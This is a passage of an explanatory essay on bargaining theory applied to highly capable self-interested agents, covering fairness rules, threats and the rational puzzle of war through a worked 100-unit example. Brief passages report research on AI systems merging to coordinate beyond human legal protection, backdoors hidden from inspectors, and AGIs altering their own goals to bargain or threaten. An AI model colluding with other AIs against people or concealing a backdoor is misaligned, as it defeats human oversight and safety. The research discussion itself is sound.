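# Efficiency, fairness and stability of bargaining among greatly enhanced self-interested agents

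## The question and the terms it needs

Bargaining is how agents who want different things settle on an arrangement that each prefers to no arrangement. Two states bargain when they draw a border, as do a buyer and a seller haggling over a house. Bargaining has been studied extensively in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, mostly with people, firms or states in mind. A smaller and more speculative literature covers how bargaining would change if the bargainers were far more capable than any person and no more generous.

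Such bargainers might be AI systems, people with greatly enhanced minds, or organisations built out of both. Most of the literature discusses AI systems, but the question applies to any agents that are both self-interested and augmented. A self-interested agent acts only on its own goals, whatever they are, and gives the goals of others no weight for their own sake. An agent whose only goal is to save rainforests counts as self-interested if it would help with somebody else's project only as a way of saving more rainforest. An augmented agent can plan, predict, inspect others, bind itself or use force far better than humans can today, because something has raised these abilities without changing its goals.

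The question is whether greatly enhanced, self-interested agents who could all gain by agreeing would waste none of the possible gains, divide them fairly, and reach an agreement that lasts. People tend to use the word "cooperation" for all three, which causes confusion because an outcome can pass one of these tests and fail the others.

### Two agents and 100 units

Suppose two agents, A and B, both claim 100 units of a resource such as land or energy. They can agree on how to divide it, or they can fight. A fight destroys 20 units, the winner takes the remaining 80, and A wins with probability 0.6.

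The value of the fight to each agent depends on its utility, a number that expresses how much the agent wants an outcome. Utility is scaled so that a gamble is worth the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. In version 1 of the example, both agents value every unit equally, so utility is the number of units. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 80 = 48 to A and 0.4 × 80 = 32 to B. Most people, by contrast, would refuse a coin toss that either doubled everything they owned or wiped it out, because a second fortune would mean less to them than the first. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, pointed out in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that an AI system could lack this caution and value each extra unit of wealth equally.

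The pair (48, 32) is the disagreement point, which is what each agent expects to get if they reach no agreement. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) gives the standard formal definition of a two-player bargaining problem: a set F of feasible agreements, each written as a pair of utilities, and a disagreement point d = (d₁, d₂). The gains from agreement are what F offers beyond d. In version 1, a fight would destroy 20 units, so the gains from peace are 20, and any full division that gives A more than 48 units and less than 68 leaves both agents better off than fighting.

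In version 2, B wants only 30 units. Fighting is worth the same to A as before, but B would value only 30 of the 80 units it could win, so fighting is worth 0.4 × 30 = 12 to B. An agreement could give B its full 30 units and A the other 70. Compared with fighting, B would gain 18 and A would gain 22. Measured in units, the total gain has doubled to 40, although the resource and the fight are unchanged.

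| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What B wants | every unit | 30 units |
| Worth of fighting to A | 48 | 48 |
| Worth of fighting to B | 32 | 12 |
| A's share in divisions that both prefer to fighting | between 48 and 68 | between 48 and 88 |
| A's share in those that also waste nothing | between 48 and 68 | from 70 to just under 88 |

Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays on the long-term future, calls two outlooks "resource-compatible" when the same resources can almost fully satisfy both, which puts them at the far end of this scale. In one example, a majority with ordinary moral views gets the Milky Way and a minority who want the greatest total welfare get every other reachable galaxy, so each group gets nearly everything it cares about.

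An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no change could make one agent better off without making another worse off. Fighting is inefficient in both versions, and in version 1 this is true even in hindsight. If A fights and wins, A has 80 units and B has none, but both would have done better with a peaceful division of 90 to 10. Why would intelligent agents ever fight, then? Clifton calls this the inefficiency puzzle of war in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system better than people at most tasks.) The usual answers involve private information, promises that nobody can enforce and incompatible commitments.

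Efficiency is a weak requirement, though. In version 1, every division that uses up all 100 units is efficient, even one that gives A everything. In version 2, an equal division is inefficient, because B could pass 20 useless units to A at no loss to itself. Efficiency also doesn't determine which division is fair. In version 1, an equal division gives A 50 units, a division in proportion to the chance of winning gives A 60, and halving the gains gives A 58, which is 48 plus half of 20. All three are efficient, and both agents prefer any of them to a fight. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one division for every problem of this kind, and A and B may well favour different rules.

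The example also assumes that A and B have compatible goals, meaning that there is some outcome both prefer to conflict. Clifton describes two ways this could fail. An agent might be purely spiteful and want only to minimise what the other gets, or it might be unforgiving and prefer punishing the other indefinitely to accepting any settlement but its favourite. Clifton thinks both are unlikely in pure form, but milder forms still shrink the set of deals that both agents prefer to conflict.

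The arithmetic of version 1 shows roughly how much spite shrinks the room for a deal. Suppose B subtracts from its own units s times whatever A gets. B then prefers a deal that gives A x units when (100 − x) − sx is greater than 32 − 48s, or when x is less than 48 + 20/(1 + s). With no spite the limit is 68, as before. With s = 1, when a unit going to A bothers B as much as a unit missing from its own share, the limit falls to 58 and the room for agreement is halved. Such a B is not strictly self-interested, since it gives another agent's success a negative weight, but the example shows that the room for a deal depends on what the agents want as well as on how clever they are.

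### Equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

Whether an agreement lasts depends on what each party could gain by breaking it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could gain by changing only their own. In symbols, the strategies s form an equilibrium if uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative strategy s′ᵢ, where uᵢ is player i's utility and s₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies. If no outside power enforces an agreement, self-interested agents will keep it only when keeping it is an equilibrium.

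The prisoner's dilemma is the classic case of a good outcome that is not an equilibrium. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Once A and B have agreed on a division, cooperating could mean honouring it, and defecting could mean attacking without warning. Baumann sets out payoffs for this game and two related ones, chicken and the stag hunt. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff, and the last column excludes strategies that choose at random.

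| Game | Both cooperate | Only the second defects | Only the first defects | Both defect | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | both defect |
| Chicken | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | exactly one defects |
| Stag hunt | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | both cooperate, or both defect |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects gets 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Baumann calls the first motive for defecting greed and the second fear. Since defecting is better whatever the other does, both players defect and get 1 each, which is the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto-efficient. Chicken has only greed and the stag hunt has only fear. Both games have efficient equilibria, but each player has to guess which equilibrium the other is heading for, and in chicken the players also disagree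 about which is best.

Repetition can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium even in the prisoner's dilemma, because players who expect to meet again can be deterred by the prospect that defection will be answered with defection. However, the definition of equilibrium covers only departures by one player at a time. Among three or more agents, a coalition (a group that acts together and shares the result) may be able to profit by departing even when no single member could.

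### What augmentation might change

"Augmented" covers several abilities, and they need not push bargaining in the same direction.

Skill at planning helps agents find deals, though it also helps them plan wars. In version 2, somebody has to notice that 30 units satisfy B, and real negotiations have many more dimensions than one. Forethought expects that enormous numbers of superintelligent delegates could spend ample time searching for arrangements that benefit everyone, using resources that are tiny compared with the gains.

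Better prediction can both help and hinder bargaining. An agent that foresees retaliation has a reason not to betray, and two agents who both know the odds of a fight have less to argue about. But Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some mutually beneficial deals exist only because the parties share the same uncertainty about the future. If neither A nor B knows which of them will turn out stronger, both might welcome a promise to share equally, as a kind of insurance. Once they can forecast the answer, the stronger one no longer has a reason to sign.

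The ability to reveal one's own workings differs from prediction because the agent being examined has to help. If B is stronger than it looks, it would like to prove this, but saying so isn't enough because a weak B would say the same. Clifton suggests that agents could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect one another, and have them send back only the information needed to strike a bargain. Limiting what the copies send back matters because full disclosure might also expose a weakness that the other side could use.

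An agent that can bind itself can make a credible commitment, a promise or threat that others can see it will carry out. If A and B both had this ability, they could escape the prisoner's dilemma by each committing to cooperate if the other does. But A could also commit to a threat. Clifton notes that even if perfect powers of commitment and disclosure would remove some causes of conflict, a partial improvement in these powers might make matters worse, for instance by emboldening agents to make more threats.

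Another power is building successors, which people can do only in a loose sense. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the most compelling account of how this power could be used. In that account, two AI systems jointly build a third, each verifies that it has no hidden bias towards the other side, and both let it decide. Agents that can't rewrite themselves might still be able to do this.

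Force changes the disagreement point more directly than any of the other abilities. If A's chance of winning in version 1 rises from 0.6 to 0.9, fighting becomes worth 72 to A and 8 to B. The gains from agreement are still 20, but A will no longer accept less than 72. If instead weapons improve so that a fight destroys 2 units rather than 20, the gains shrink to 2, and the agents lose very little by failing to agree.

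The order in which these abilities arrive may matter as much as their eventual level. Clifton describes a period in which AI systems can already start destructive conflicts but cannot yet design successors or examine an opponent's inner workings. In that period they might be little better than people at solving the problems of secrecy and trust. Even a correct forecast about agents at the limit of every ability might therefore not apply to the years when the important bargains happen.

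The condition that goals stay unchanged also needs qualifying, because it covers only the augmentation itself, and an agent may later change its goals for strategic reasons. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AGI might have reason to alter its own utility function, because an agent with suitable goals can promise, bargain, threaten and resist blackmail more effectively. (The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.) For example, an agent that came to value keeping its word for its own sake would be easier to trust. The cleanest way to handle such cases is to treat the change as self-binding and judge the result by the agent's original goals.

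### The case for expecting very good cooperation

An influential short statement of the optimistic view comes from Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory and AI. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai argued that AIs will probably coordinate with one another more easily and on a larger scale than humans can, for example by merging into a single agent with a combined utility function. Dai also saw a danger for humans in this. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people could live comfortably among far more capable robots if the robots kept peace among themselves through the same laws that protected human property. Dai replied that agents able to merge would not need such laws, so humans could not rely on them for protection.

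Dafoe calls the strong form of this view the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". As he described it to 80,000 Hours, AGIs get better at cooperating as their general ability grows, until they can solve even global coordination problems among themselves. If that is true, nobody needs to work on cooperation separately, since it would follow from making AGI safe. Dafoe has doubts about the hypothesis, but names Shulman and the AI researcher Paul Christiano as people who have argued for it.

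An answer in the 2023 forum discussion *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* bases this claim on two premises: sufficiently intelligent AIs will see that coordination gets them more of what they want, and they will be clever enough to overcome the obstacles to it. The first premise is easy to accept. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, had already argued that agents with different values may expect to do better from a compromise than from a winner-takes-all contest, and in version 1 a guaranteed 58 units is clearly better than a gamble worth 48. The claim depends mostly on the second premise, which is persuasive when the obstacle is ignorance or the time and resources that negotiating takes, but much less so when the obstacle is another, equally clever agent with a reason to hide something.

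Baumann rejects the inference. He argues that intelligence does not automatically bring cooperation or good bargaining, because that is "a distinct skill", and he cites humanity's long record of wars. That record shows that human-level intelligence is not enough, but it doesn't rule out that a higher level would be. Dafoe's doubts, in the 80,000 Hours interview, bear more directly on augmented agents. People share a biology and much of a culture, they can read one another's faces, and democracies can read one another's newspapers. AI systems might have stranger goals and be more opaque. An AI system might even contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that reverses its behaviour, so subtle that an inspector able to examine every part of the system would miss it. In the strongest version of this argument, AIs would cooperate with each other less well than people do.

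Dafoe usefully distinguishes skill at cooperation from niceness. A negotiator who represents A should be loyal to A and still be good at finding deals that B will accept. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) makes this skill measurable by defining an agent's cooperative intelligence as the extent to which it achieves mutual gains across many environments and with many different partners. An agent could score well on that measure without caring about its partners. Making each AI system faithful to its owner would not be enough to prevent conflict, because faithful agents can still clash when their owners' interests diverge, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*.

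Even the strong form of the super-cooperation hypothesis answers only part of the question. It predicts that augmented agents would avoid waste and manage to bind themselves to their agreements, but not whether A ends up with 50 units or 67. Dafoe also stresses that better cooperation within a group may harm those outside it. Critics of the hypothesis raise two separate objections. One is that cooperation among augmented agents would be fragile, so bargains they all wanted could still fail or fall apart. The other is that an agent much stronger than the rest would not need to bargain.

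## What would count as a fair division

Version 1 of the example left several divisions that all looked fair in some way. Economists have tried to narrow such choices down with axioms, which are properties a reasonable bargaining solution ought to have, such as never wasting anything. They list a few axioms and prove that only one rule satisfies them all. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains that some people treat the resulting rule as a prediction of what bargainers will agree on, and others as the advice a good arbitrator would give. A rule that is good advice might still predict badly, since self-interested agents won't accept a division merely because it is fair.

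### Nash's rule and its main rival

This line of work began with the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two highly rational people who are equally skilled at bargaining and fully know each other's preferences. In modern terms, Nash required four things of a solution:

- It is Pareto-efficient.
- If the problem looks the same from both sides, both agents get the same utility.
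- Measuring one agent's utility in different units does not change the agreement (scale invariance).
- If some options disappear but the chosen agreement is still available, the choice stays the same (contraction independence).

Only one rule satisfies all four. Among the agreements that leave neither agent below the disagreement point, it picks the one with the largest product of gains, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

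To prove this, choose units so that disagreement is worth (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product is worth (1, 1). No feasible agreement can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that agreement and otherwise (1, 1) would have a product above 1, which is the maximum. Now add imaginary agreements until the feasible set is symmetric and its outer edge is the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. In this larger set, efficiency and symmetry leave only (1, 1). Since (1, 1) is still feasible when the imaginary agreements are removed, contraction independence implies that it is also the solution to the original problem.

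In version 1, if A gets x units, the product is (x − 48)(68 − x), which is largest at x = 58. In version 2, B has no use for more than 30 units, so A gets at least 70 in any efficient deal. The product is now (x − 48)(88 − x), which falls as x rises from 70, so Nash's rule gives A 70 and B 30.

Contraction independence is the controversial axiom. Suppose disagreement is worth 0 to two agents, each could get 100 if the other got nothing, and the best compromise, which Nash's rule selects, gives each of them 75. Then a new deal becomes available, worth 100 to the first agent and 70 to the second. Nash's rule now selects the new deal, because 100 × 70 is more than 75 × 75. The second agent's payoff falls from 75 to 70, even though the second agent could now get at least as much as before for any given payoff to the first.

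Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms singles out a different rule. They kept the other three and replaced contraction independence with individual monotonicity: new options should not hurt an agent if they leave the other agent's best hope unchanged. An agent's best hope, written aᵢ, is the most it could get from any deal that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule picks the efficient agreement at which both agents get the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

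(u₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂)

After the discovery in the last example, this rule gives both agents about 77, using a lottery between the new deal and the second agent's favourite outcome.

In version 2, the most A can get is 88, a gain of 40 over fighting, and the most B can get is 30, a gain of 18. Each agent gets 40/58, or about 69%, of its largest possible gain, which leaves A with about 75.6 and B with about 24.4. B does worse than under Nash's rule because its largest possible gain is smaller than A's.

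### Rules that compare one agent's utility with another's

The equal-gains, or egalitarian, rule gives both agents the largest equal gains in utility over the disagreement point that the feasible set allows. The utilitarian rule maximises a weighted sum of utilities, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂.

| Rule | Version 1 (A, B) | Version 2 (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 58, 42 | 70, 30 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 58, 42 | about 75.6, 24.4 |
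| Equal gains | 58, 42 | 66, 30, with 4 units unused |
| Sum of utilities, equal weights | every full division ties | every full division that gives A 70 or more ties |

The equal-gains rule wastes 4 units in version 2 because B can't gain more than 18 and the rule holds A to the same gain. As Kıbrıs notes, the rule guarantees only weak efficiency, meaning that no alternative would make both agents better off. Letting A keep the spare units would avoid the waste, but it leads back to 70 and 30. Unlike Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, though, the equal-gains rule never leaves an agent worse off when new options of any kind appear, so no agent has a motive to suppress a discovery that would help the other.

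Maximising the sum of utilities is fragile in a different way, because the result can depend heavily on how the utilities are weighted. In version 1, the slightest extra weight on A's utility gives A all 100 units, so B would rather fight. Restricting the rule to deals that both prefer to fighting still gives the favoured agent nearly all the gains. Dai's idea of AIs merging into one agent with a combined utility function has the same problem, since most of the bargaining would be over the weights.

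Both rules also need a common scale for the two agents' utilities. Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rules don't, because they satisfy scale invariance. In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack barter small possessions, and under the solution Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Nash warns that the utility functions are arbitrary. Multiplying all of Jack's numbers by three would describe the same preferences, but Jack would then seem to gain more than Bill, 15 to 12.

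Such changes do affect the equal-gains rule's result. If we count each of B's units in version 1 as 2 points of utility instead of 1, B would make the same choices, but equalising the gains gives A about 61.3 units instead of 58. People can sometimes choose a scale by appealing to shared needs, such as food or relief from pain, but an agent that wants rainforests and an agent that wants mathematical proofs have no such common ground. They could adopt a convention, for instance that each agent's utility runs from 0 at disagreement to 1 at its best hope. Equalising gains on that scale is the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule again, so B would have reason to object to the convention in version 2.

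The remaining rules are scale invariant but not neutral, because they still respond to attitudes to risk. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff between 0 and 1, and the candidate wants it high. If neither side is averse to risk, Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule both set the tariff at 0.5. If the candidate is more cautious, with utility equal to the square root of the tariff, Nash's rule sets it at about 0.33 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule at 0.38. Dafoe thought it possible that an AI system would value each extra unit of wealth equally. Such a system would do well against cautious humans under either rule, even if it bargained no better than they did.

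### Two fair-minded agents who still disagree

Suppose A and B in version 2 both sincerely want a fair division and know everything about the problem. A thinks individual monotonicity is the better axiom and asks for 75.6 units, while B finds contraction independence more convincing and asks for 30. Their claims add up to 105.6 units, but there are only 100. A respectable theory supports each claim, and neither agent has made a mistake in reasoning.

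Either agent would still do better under the other's preferred rule than by fighting. A would gain 22 from Nash's division, and B would gain about 12.4 from the Kalai-Smorodinsky division. So each has a reason to expect the other to yield, and if both hold firm, the outcome depends on what they have committed to.

The agents could bargain over the rule itself. Kıbrıs describes a game by the economist Eric van Damme in which each agent names a bargaining rule. If the two rules give different answers, the agents discard every outcome that gives either of them more than its own rule gave it, then apply both rules again. In version 2, B's rule keeps giving A 70 and B 30. A's rule first gives A 75.6. Discarding the outcomes above that lowers the most A could get, so the rule next gives A about 72.2, then about 70.9, and so on towards 70. Van Damme showed that, for a large class of rules, the game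 has only one equilibrium, in which both agents name Nash's rule.

That result strengthens the case for Nash's rule as a prediction. So does Ariel Rubinstein's model of haggling, in which two impatient players take turns making offers. Kıbrıs reports that the model's outcome approaches Nash's division as the players become more patient. However, an agent that prefers the Kalai-Smorodinsky division has no obvious reason to accept van Damme's procedure, since it can predict the outcome.

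### Choosing a threat

All the rules so far take the disagreement point as given, except the utilitarian rule, which ignores it. The divisions the other rules give depend heavily on it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) point out in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* that a party that stands to gain little from agreement has the stronger position. This is why none of these other rules gives 50 and 50 in version 1, where A starts ahead because it is better at fighting.

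A's strength can count twice, by raising both its disagreement payoff and its share of the gains. Without the symmetry axiom, Nash's argument allows a family of weighted rules that maximise (u₁ − d₁)^p (u₂ − d₂)^(1−p), where p is the first agent's bargaining power. If we set p to A's chance of winning, 0.6, A gets 48 + 0.6 × 20 = 60 units in version 1. This divides the total in proportion to the odds, which Tomasik suggests is roughly what a compromise would produce. Tomasik accepts that compromises are "necessarily weighted by power", even though this conflicts with the intuition that everyone deserves an equal say.

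Agents can also change the disagreement point on purpose. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to cover threats. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe the model in two stages. Each player first chooses the threat that most improves its final share, and the pair of threats fixes the disagreement point. The players then receive the Nash solution relative to that point, without carrying out their threats.

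In version 1, where both agents value every unit equally, the result reduces to a simple formula:

A's share = (100 + d_A − d_B)/2

A therefore wants a threat that makes its own disagreement payoff as large as possible compared with B's, and B wants the reverse. Suppose B invents a weapon that, if used in a fight, would reduce A's expected payoff by 10 units and B's by 1. The disagreement point moves from (48, 32) to (38, 31), and A's share falls from 58 to 53.5, so B gains 4.5 units without ever firing the weapon. In general, a threat that would reduce the victim's payoff by h and the threatener's by c is worth (h − c)/2 to the threatener, so each side gains by developing anything that would hurt the other side more than itself.

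The cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, generalises this formula. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) illustrates it with two hot-dog vendors who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1, and they split the customers equally if they choose the same place. Acting independently, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. If the second went to the airport instead, they would earn $600 and $80, the largest possible total.

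To find the CoCo value, Kalai and Kalai split the game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players receive the average of their two payoffs, so they want the same thing, and the best they can do is $340 each. In the competitive part, each player receives half the difference between its own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. With best play on both sides, the first vendor wins $100 and the second loses $100. Adding the two parts gives the first vendor $440 and the second $240. In practice, the first vendor takes the beach, earns $600 and pays the second $160 to stay at the airport.

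When the players can make payments that both value in the same linear way, Nash's rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and the equal-gains rule all lead to this one division. The disagreement over 5.6 units in version 2 arises because B has no use for extra units, so units can't serve as money. If A could pay B in something else that both valued linearly, that disagreement would disappear, but the division would still depend on threats. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) describes the competitive part as a transfer from the strategically weaker player to the stronger one.

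Abreu and Pearce reached nearly the same payoffs as Nash's threat model without assuming that players are bound to their threats from the start. In their model, two impatient players interact repeatedly while they negotiate, and they can sign enforceable contracts. Each player has a small chance of being a stubborn type that follows a fixed strategy. When that chance is close to zero, a rational player can secure almost exactly the payoff from Nash's threat model by imitating a stubborn type that always demands that payoff and carries out the corresponding threat until the other side gives in.

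### Rules that reward threats less

In the forum post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor objects that the CoCo value encourages everyone to invent nastier ways of hurting one another. If I have an option that I don't care about but that you would pay $1,000 to avoid, the CoCo value entitles me to $500. Diffractor traces the problem to one of the value's axioms, that gaining an extra option never lowers a player's payoff. In the game of chicken, a driver whose car was built without a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent swerves. With a steering wheel, the same driver may do worse, because the opponent can demand that they take turns swerving. Sensible players might therefore treat someone who can't avoid doing harm differently from someone who chooses to threaten it.

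Diffractor instead proposes that the disagreement point be an equilibrium, so that each side's fallback is its best response if talks fail, and that the remaining gains be split equally. B then gains nothing from its weapon. After talks fail, B would lose a unit by using it and get no benefit, so the fallback returns to (48, 32) and A gets 58 again. The proposal removes threats that an agent would not want to carry out, but the fallback still includes the ordinary fight, so A keeps the full advantage of being stronger.

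Diffractor admits that a game may have many equilibria, with no principled way to choose among them, and that it is unclear how to extend the idea beyond two players. Kohlberg and Neyman's *Cooperative Strategic Games* (2017) does cover many players, but its theory is built on effective threats. A deeper objection, raised in a reply to the post, is that an agent that can choose its whole policy in advance could choose to carry out the threat if talks fail, which would make the threat credible after all. The reply adds that agents might alter their own preferences before bargaining to shift the equilibrium.

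Threats are also hard to define. Suppose B owns a spare part that is worthless to B and worth 50 to A. Refusing to hand it over leaves B no worse off and A 50 worse off, so judged by payoffs alone it looks just like a threat. Most people would still call it an ordinary refusal to trade. If B got nothing for sparing A such losses, B would also get nothing for the part, and would have no reason to make or keep such parts. To separate the two cases, we need a view of what A was entitled to before B came along.

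### Gauthier's baseline

The philosopher David Gauthier offered such a view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which tries to derive morality from bargaining among rational agents who need not care about one another. His rule for dividing the gains is minimax relative concession. An agent's relative concession is the share of its largest possible gain that it gives up, (aᵢ − uᵢ)/(aᵢ − dᵢ), and the rule picks the agreement that minimizes the largest such concession. With two agents this normally coincides with the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. In version 2, a split of 70 and 30 would have A concede 45% of its possible gain and B concede nothing. The rule picks 75.6 and 24.4, where both concede about 31%.

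Gauthier's more distinctive claim is that the disagreement point must exclude anything an agent gained by making others worse off than they would have been without the interaction, unless the agent had to do so to avoid becoming worse off itself. Suppose that in version 1 each agent had produced 50 of the units by its own work before the dispute began. The odds of a fight would then be irrelevant. The baseline would be 50 each, which leaves nothing to divide, so each agent would keep what it made. A would get 50, instead of the 58 it would have got by bargaining under the threat of a fight.

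Gauthier argues that a self-interested A would give up 8 units because people have no reason to keep a bargain that rests on coercion once the coercion stops. In his story, slave owners free their slaves in return for a promise of continued service, and the freed slaves then see no reason to serve. The argument has force for people, who find it hard to bind themselves, but it is weaker for augmented agents. If A could make B's promise binding at signing, A would not need B's continued consent. Gauthier also held that rational agents would adopt a lasting disposition to cooperate on fair terms, but that helps only if others can detect the disposition and are able to turn away those who lack it. A strong agent may find partners anyway. Gauthier's baseline is attractive as a standard of fairness, but self-interest alone gives the stronger side little reason to accept it.

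### Fairness by precedent

Conventions can also settle a division without appeal to axioms. In *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993), H. Peyton Young considered two large populations, such as landlords and tenants, whose members meet in pairs and each demand a share of the crop. If the two demands add up to no more than the whole crop, both get what they asked for, and otherwise they get nothing. Each player usually makes the best reply to a sample of recent demands, but occasionally makes a mistake. In the very long run, if mistakes are rare enough, the populations spend nearly all their time at a division close to a weighted Nash solution, and the side whose members sample more past demands does better. If people sometimes switch roles, the lasting convention is an equal split.

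Unfair conventions can emerge as easily as fair ones. In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2001) simulated agents who demand 30, 50 or 70 units out of 100 and remember only a limited number of past encounters. When the agents carried a visible but meaningless tag, such as a colour, agents of one colour sometimes came to always demand 70 while agents of the other always settled for 30. Equal division was still the most stable pattern in the very long run, but an unequal one could last for a very long time if the population was large or memories were long.

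These models assume many similar agents who meet often and act on past experience without looking far ahead. A handful of augmented agents who bargain once over something enormous would meet none of these assumptions. The models are more relevant if such agents make billions of small bargains a day, or if they inherit precedents from people. In either case, an arbitrary starting point could influence how they divide things for a long time, even if they recognise that it is arbitrary.

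### What greater ability could settle

Kalai and Kalai show that a computer can calculate the CoCo value efficiently once it has the payoffs. Greater ability would therefore help more with finding the payoffs and the possible agreements than with this calculation. A and B might, for instance, discover another good that could serve as money between them, which would end their dispute over axioms.

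Where no such good exists, it is hard to see how more intelligence would help. Individual monotonicity and contraction independence are both consistent, and an agent that understood each of them perfectly could still prefer the one that gives it more. The same is true of the choice of baseline, where greater ability may even do harm, because agents that are better at inventing things will also be better at inventing threats. If A and B each develop a weapon that shifts the division by 4.5 units in its owner's favor, the effects cancel and both have paid for the research. They would do better to agree, before either can forecast who would win the arms race, that such weapons won't count.

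## Why rational bargainers can still fail to agree

Agents who disagree about what is fair still have a strong reason to settle. In version 1 of the example, where A and B both want every unit, any full division that gives A between 48 and 68 units is better for both than fighting. The simplest models of bargaining predict that rational agents with no private information will settle immediately. Theories of conflict offer explanations for why real bargainers sometimes don't.

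### Haggling with nothing to hide

The usual benchmark is Ariel Rubinstein's model of haggling, from *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie. The other player either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes a counter-offer in the next round. Each player would rather have a given share sooner than later. In the best-known version, each round of waiting multiplies the value of a share by δ₁ for player 1 and δ₂ for player 2, where both numbers are below 1 and a more patient player has a higher one.

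Let x₁ be the share player 1 gets when it is player 1's turn to propose, and x₂ the share player 2 gets on its own turn. Player 2 will accept any offer of at least δ₂x₂, because that is what waiting for its own turn is worth. Player 1 therefore offers exactly that much and keeps x₁ = 1 − δ₂x₂. By the same reasoning, x₂ = 1 − δ₁x₁. Solving the two equations gives:

x₁ = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂)

This is the only equilibrium in which no player relies on a threat it would not want to carry out. The players agree in the first round because both can work out how the bargaining would end, and waiting would only leave them worse off.

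Suppose A and B haggle in this way over the 20 units of gains in version 1, and δ is 0.9 for both. Whoever proposes first gets about 10.5 units and the other gets 9.5. As both become more patient, the split approaches 10 each, which gives A 58 units in total, as under Nash's rule. If A is more patient than B, with a δ of 0.95 while B's is 0.9, A gets 13.8 of the 20 units by going first and 13.1 by going second.

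The prediction depends on what the agents can do while they disagree. Suppose they haggle over all 100 units, and either can leave to fight. Two very patient agents would split the units about equally, because A's threat to leave for a fight worth 48 is not believable when haggling brings 50. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let the players' payoffs during disagreement depend on how they treat each other. They showed that the game can then have several equilibria, so even agents with no secrets may have to work out which one they are in.

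### The puzzle of costly war

The political scientist James Fearon used the benchmark to pose a puzzle about war. If fighting destroys things that both sides value, rational states should look for a settlement that both prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that many familiar explanations don't address this puzzle. No world government stops states from fighting, and a state may expect to gain more from a war than from the status quo, but neither fact explains why the two sides don't find a bargain that avoids the destruction.

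In Fearon's model, A wins a war with probability p, and the war destroys value worth c_A to A and c_B to B. If both value the prize in proportion to its size, they prefer a peaceful division to war whenever A's share is between p − c_A and p + c_B. In version 1, A's chance of winning is worth 60 units before subtracting any destruction. A expects to bear 12 units of the destruction and B expects to bear 8, so the range for A's share is 48 to 68 units, as before.

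The existence of this range depends on three assumptions: there is a true probability that A would win, neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and the prize can be divided. Fearon thinks none of them is especially demanding. A prize that can't be divided could in principle explain a war between rational states, but Fearon finds this explanation less convincing than the two discussed below. Most disputes involve several issues at once, and the parties can in principle pay each other, take turns or draw lots.

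Optimism about winning can keep two sides from seeing the range of deals that would leave both better off than fighting. In version 1, both sides will prefer some deal to fighting only if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to less than 1.25. If each is certain of victory, each will insist on at least 80 units. But Fearon follows the economist John Harsanyi in holding that rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. On this view, they can disagree about the odds only if at least one of them knows something the other doesn't, which raises the question of why they don't share what they know.

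### When B doesn't know how strong A is

Suppose A's chance of winning in version 1 is either 0.6 or 0.3, and only A knows which. Fighting is worth 48 to a strong A and 24 to a weak one. It is worth 32 to B against a strong A and 56 against a weak one. If B can make a single final offer, it has two sensible choices:

- B can offer 48 units. A accepts whether it is strong or weak, and B keeps 52.
- B can offer 24 units. A weak A accepts, and B keeps 76. A strong A fights, which is worth 32 to B.

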